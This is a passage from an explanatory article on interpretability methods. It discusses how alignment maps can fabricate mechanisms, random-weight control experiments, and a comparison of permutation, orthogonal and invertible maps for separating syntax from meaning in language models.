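A match is perfect when every swap of states from real inputs has the effect the algorithm predicts. A sufficiently complicated map can achieve this because each input has its own hidden state. The map can identify the input from that state, compute the algorithm's variables and put them in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map can select a hidden state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. In this case, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only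 has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce every token in practice. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

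### Matching an algorithm to a model that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps to see whether such maps are learnable. They started with a task from Geiger and colleagues, in which the network judges whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. With rotations, interchange accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers, which suggests that the network keeps the two equalities in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

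Not every algorithm could be matched in practice. For one that stored only a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

They then tested name completion in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB ("A and B went out, A gave it to B") or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet a nonlinear map could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the match was perfect in models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task and so violate the fifth assumption, but the experiment is separate evidence that a map can supply a mechanism the model lacks.

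In the largest model, a rotation's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% from the start. The rotation therefore seems more trustworthy, but it may also learn part of the task itself, because its interchange accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, but if they also allow nonlinear maps, they have no principled way to decide how complex those maps may be.

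### Controls with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces this kind of error in a BERT model with random weights. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment.

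Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. But the classifier succeeds because positive and negative reviews use different words, and random weights can preserve some of that difference in the activations even though the model has learned nothing about sentiment.

The paper argues that researchers should treat explanations of a network as statistical inferences, state how uncertain they are and test them against explicit alternatives. For errors like this one, the most direct test is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network outscores all of 20 such copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The size of the difference also matters. Suppose the trained network has an interchange accuracy of 0.95, the random copies score between 0.82 and 0.88, and chance is 0.5. The result is significant, but training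 accounts for at most 0.13 of the score, not the full 0.45 above chance. In the name-completion experiment of Sutter and colleagues, the random models scored 1, so the same score in a trained model would be no evidence of a learned mechanism.

Other controls take less compute. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method can fit an arbitrary distinction, and randomising a single block of the network tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes passing such controls as a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may pass.

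### Syntax and meaning under three kinds of map

Even among linear maps, the choice can determine whether two functions look separate. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared three kinds of map, each of which divides a state into two subspaces and a remainder:

- A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so each subspace is a set of neurons.
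- An *orthogonal* map can rotate the state but preserves all distances.
- An *invertible* map can also stretch the state and slant its axes.

For language models, they looked for one subspace for syntax and another for meaning. Each training sentence had two partners, a paraphrase and a sentence with the same grammatical template but different content. The training objective pulled a sentence towards its paraphrase in the semantic subspace and towards its template partner in the syntactic one. In each subspace, the loss for a sentence was

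loss = −log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ)]

where z is the sentence's vector in that subspace, z⁺ is its partner's, and the sum runs over the vectors z⁻ of other sentences. The function sim measures similarity, and the constant τ determines how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far.

They tested the maps on 627 sentences from another dataset. In the syntax test, the candidates were one template partner and 70 paraphrases, and a subspace succeeded if the sentence's nearest neighbour was the template partner. The score compares the two subspaces:

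syntax score = (success rate of syntactic subspace − success rate of semantic subspace) / success rate of syntactic subspace

The semantic score reverses the roles. A score of 0 means that both subspaces do equally well, and 1 means that only the intended one ever succeeds. Because the score is a ratio, success rates of 80% and 5% give the same score as 16% and 1%, 0.94.

| Map | Pythia 160M (syntax / semantics) | Pythia 410M (syntax / semantics) | GPT-2 XL (syntax / semantics) |
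|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.48 |
| Invertible | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.66 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

The paper's main text attributes the Pythia 410M results to GPT-2 XL, but the caption and the full results in the appendix both list Pythia 410M.

Rotations largely separate syntax from meaning in these models, though a researcher who looked only for separate sets of neurons would conclude that the models mix the two. The extra freedom of invertible maps helps less consistently, and in Pythia 410M it doesn't improve the semantic score at all.

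These scores measure what one can retrieve from a state, not what the model uses. Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in recurrent networks, where the difference proved important. In networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), but ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Larger subspaces from an invertible map did produce a double dissociation:

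| Ablation | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

Permutations and rotations found no such division. Random maps with the same amount of stretching and maps trained on shuffled targets had almost no selective effect, so the invertible map doesn't seem to have created the division. In a second set of networks, invertible maps separated two unrelated tasks but not tasks that share a computation. The last row of the table shows that both judgements also depend on something outside the two subspaces, so the separation is incomplete.

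Saha and colleagues describe these controls for recurrent and vision networks, not for language models. Repeating the syntax test on a Pythia model with random weights would be especially useful. Their example sentences with the same template share words such as "through", "their" and "when", and they acknowledge that paraphrases often share words with the original. They averaged the states over all the tokens in a sentence, so even in an untrained model the averages probably reflect which words occur. A linear map might then separate grammatical words from content words even if the model had not processed any syntax.

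### What could justify a map

Success on held-out data is the most common argument for a map, but that success depends on what is held out. The nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues worked on new prompts, but their interchange accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in training. A map should therefore work for unseen values of a variable, not just for unseen prompts. Some linear maps fail this test too, such as the dog/cat subspace of Thavarasa and Sukumar, which had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl". For the onion code, one could learn the scales from the first six positions and check whether the formula predicts the last three.

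Another argument is that a simple map is less able to create a mechanism the model doesn't have. But a nonlinear map can be about as simple as a linear one, since the magnitude intervention has about as many learned parameters as a rotation. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same debate about classifiers trained to read activations and never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity. They admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the rotation's results in Pythia support a linear code. Reporting accuracy for several kinds of map at least lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of map.

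A map should also fail on networks that lack the mechanism. Random networks are the easiest control, but they differ from a trained network in almost every way. If a map fits the trained network better than random ones, training produced something the map can use, but that may not be the proposed algorithm. A stricter control is a network that solves the same task in a different way, like the GRUs that don't receive their own outputs. Researchers could create such controls with synthetic test systems by training two models to solve the same task by different known algorithms. A map that matched the same algorithm to both would be too flexible to trust.

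Some cases require evidence from outside the map. In the 1,024-unit GRUs, linear and magnitude interventions both work on held-out sequences, and neither uses an especially complex map. The evidence favouring separate subspaces comes from the gates, which show how the network writes each token into its state. For a pretrained transformer, the equivalent would be to find the heads or MLP layers that write a variable and check that they write it in the form the map assumes.
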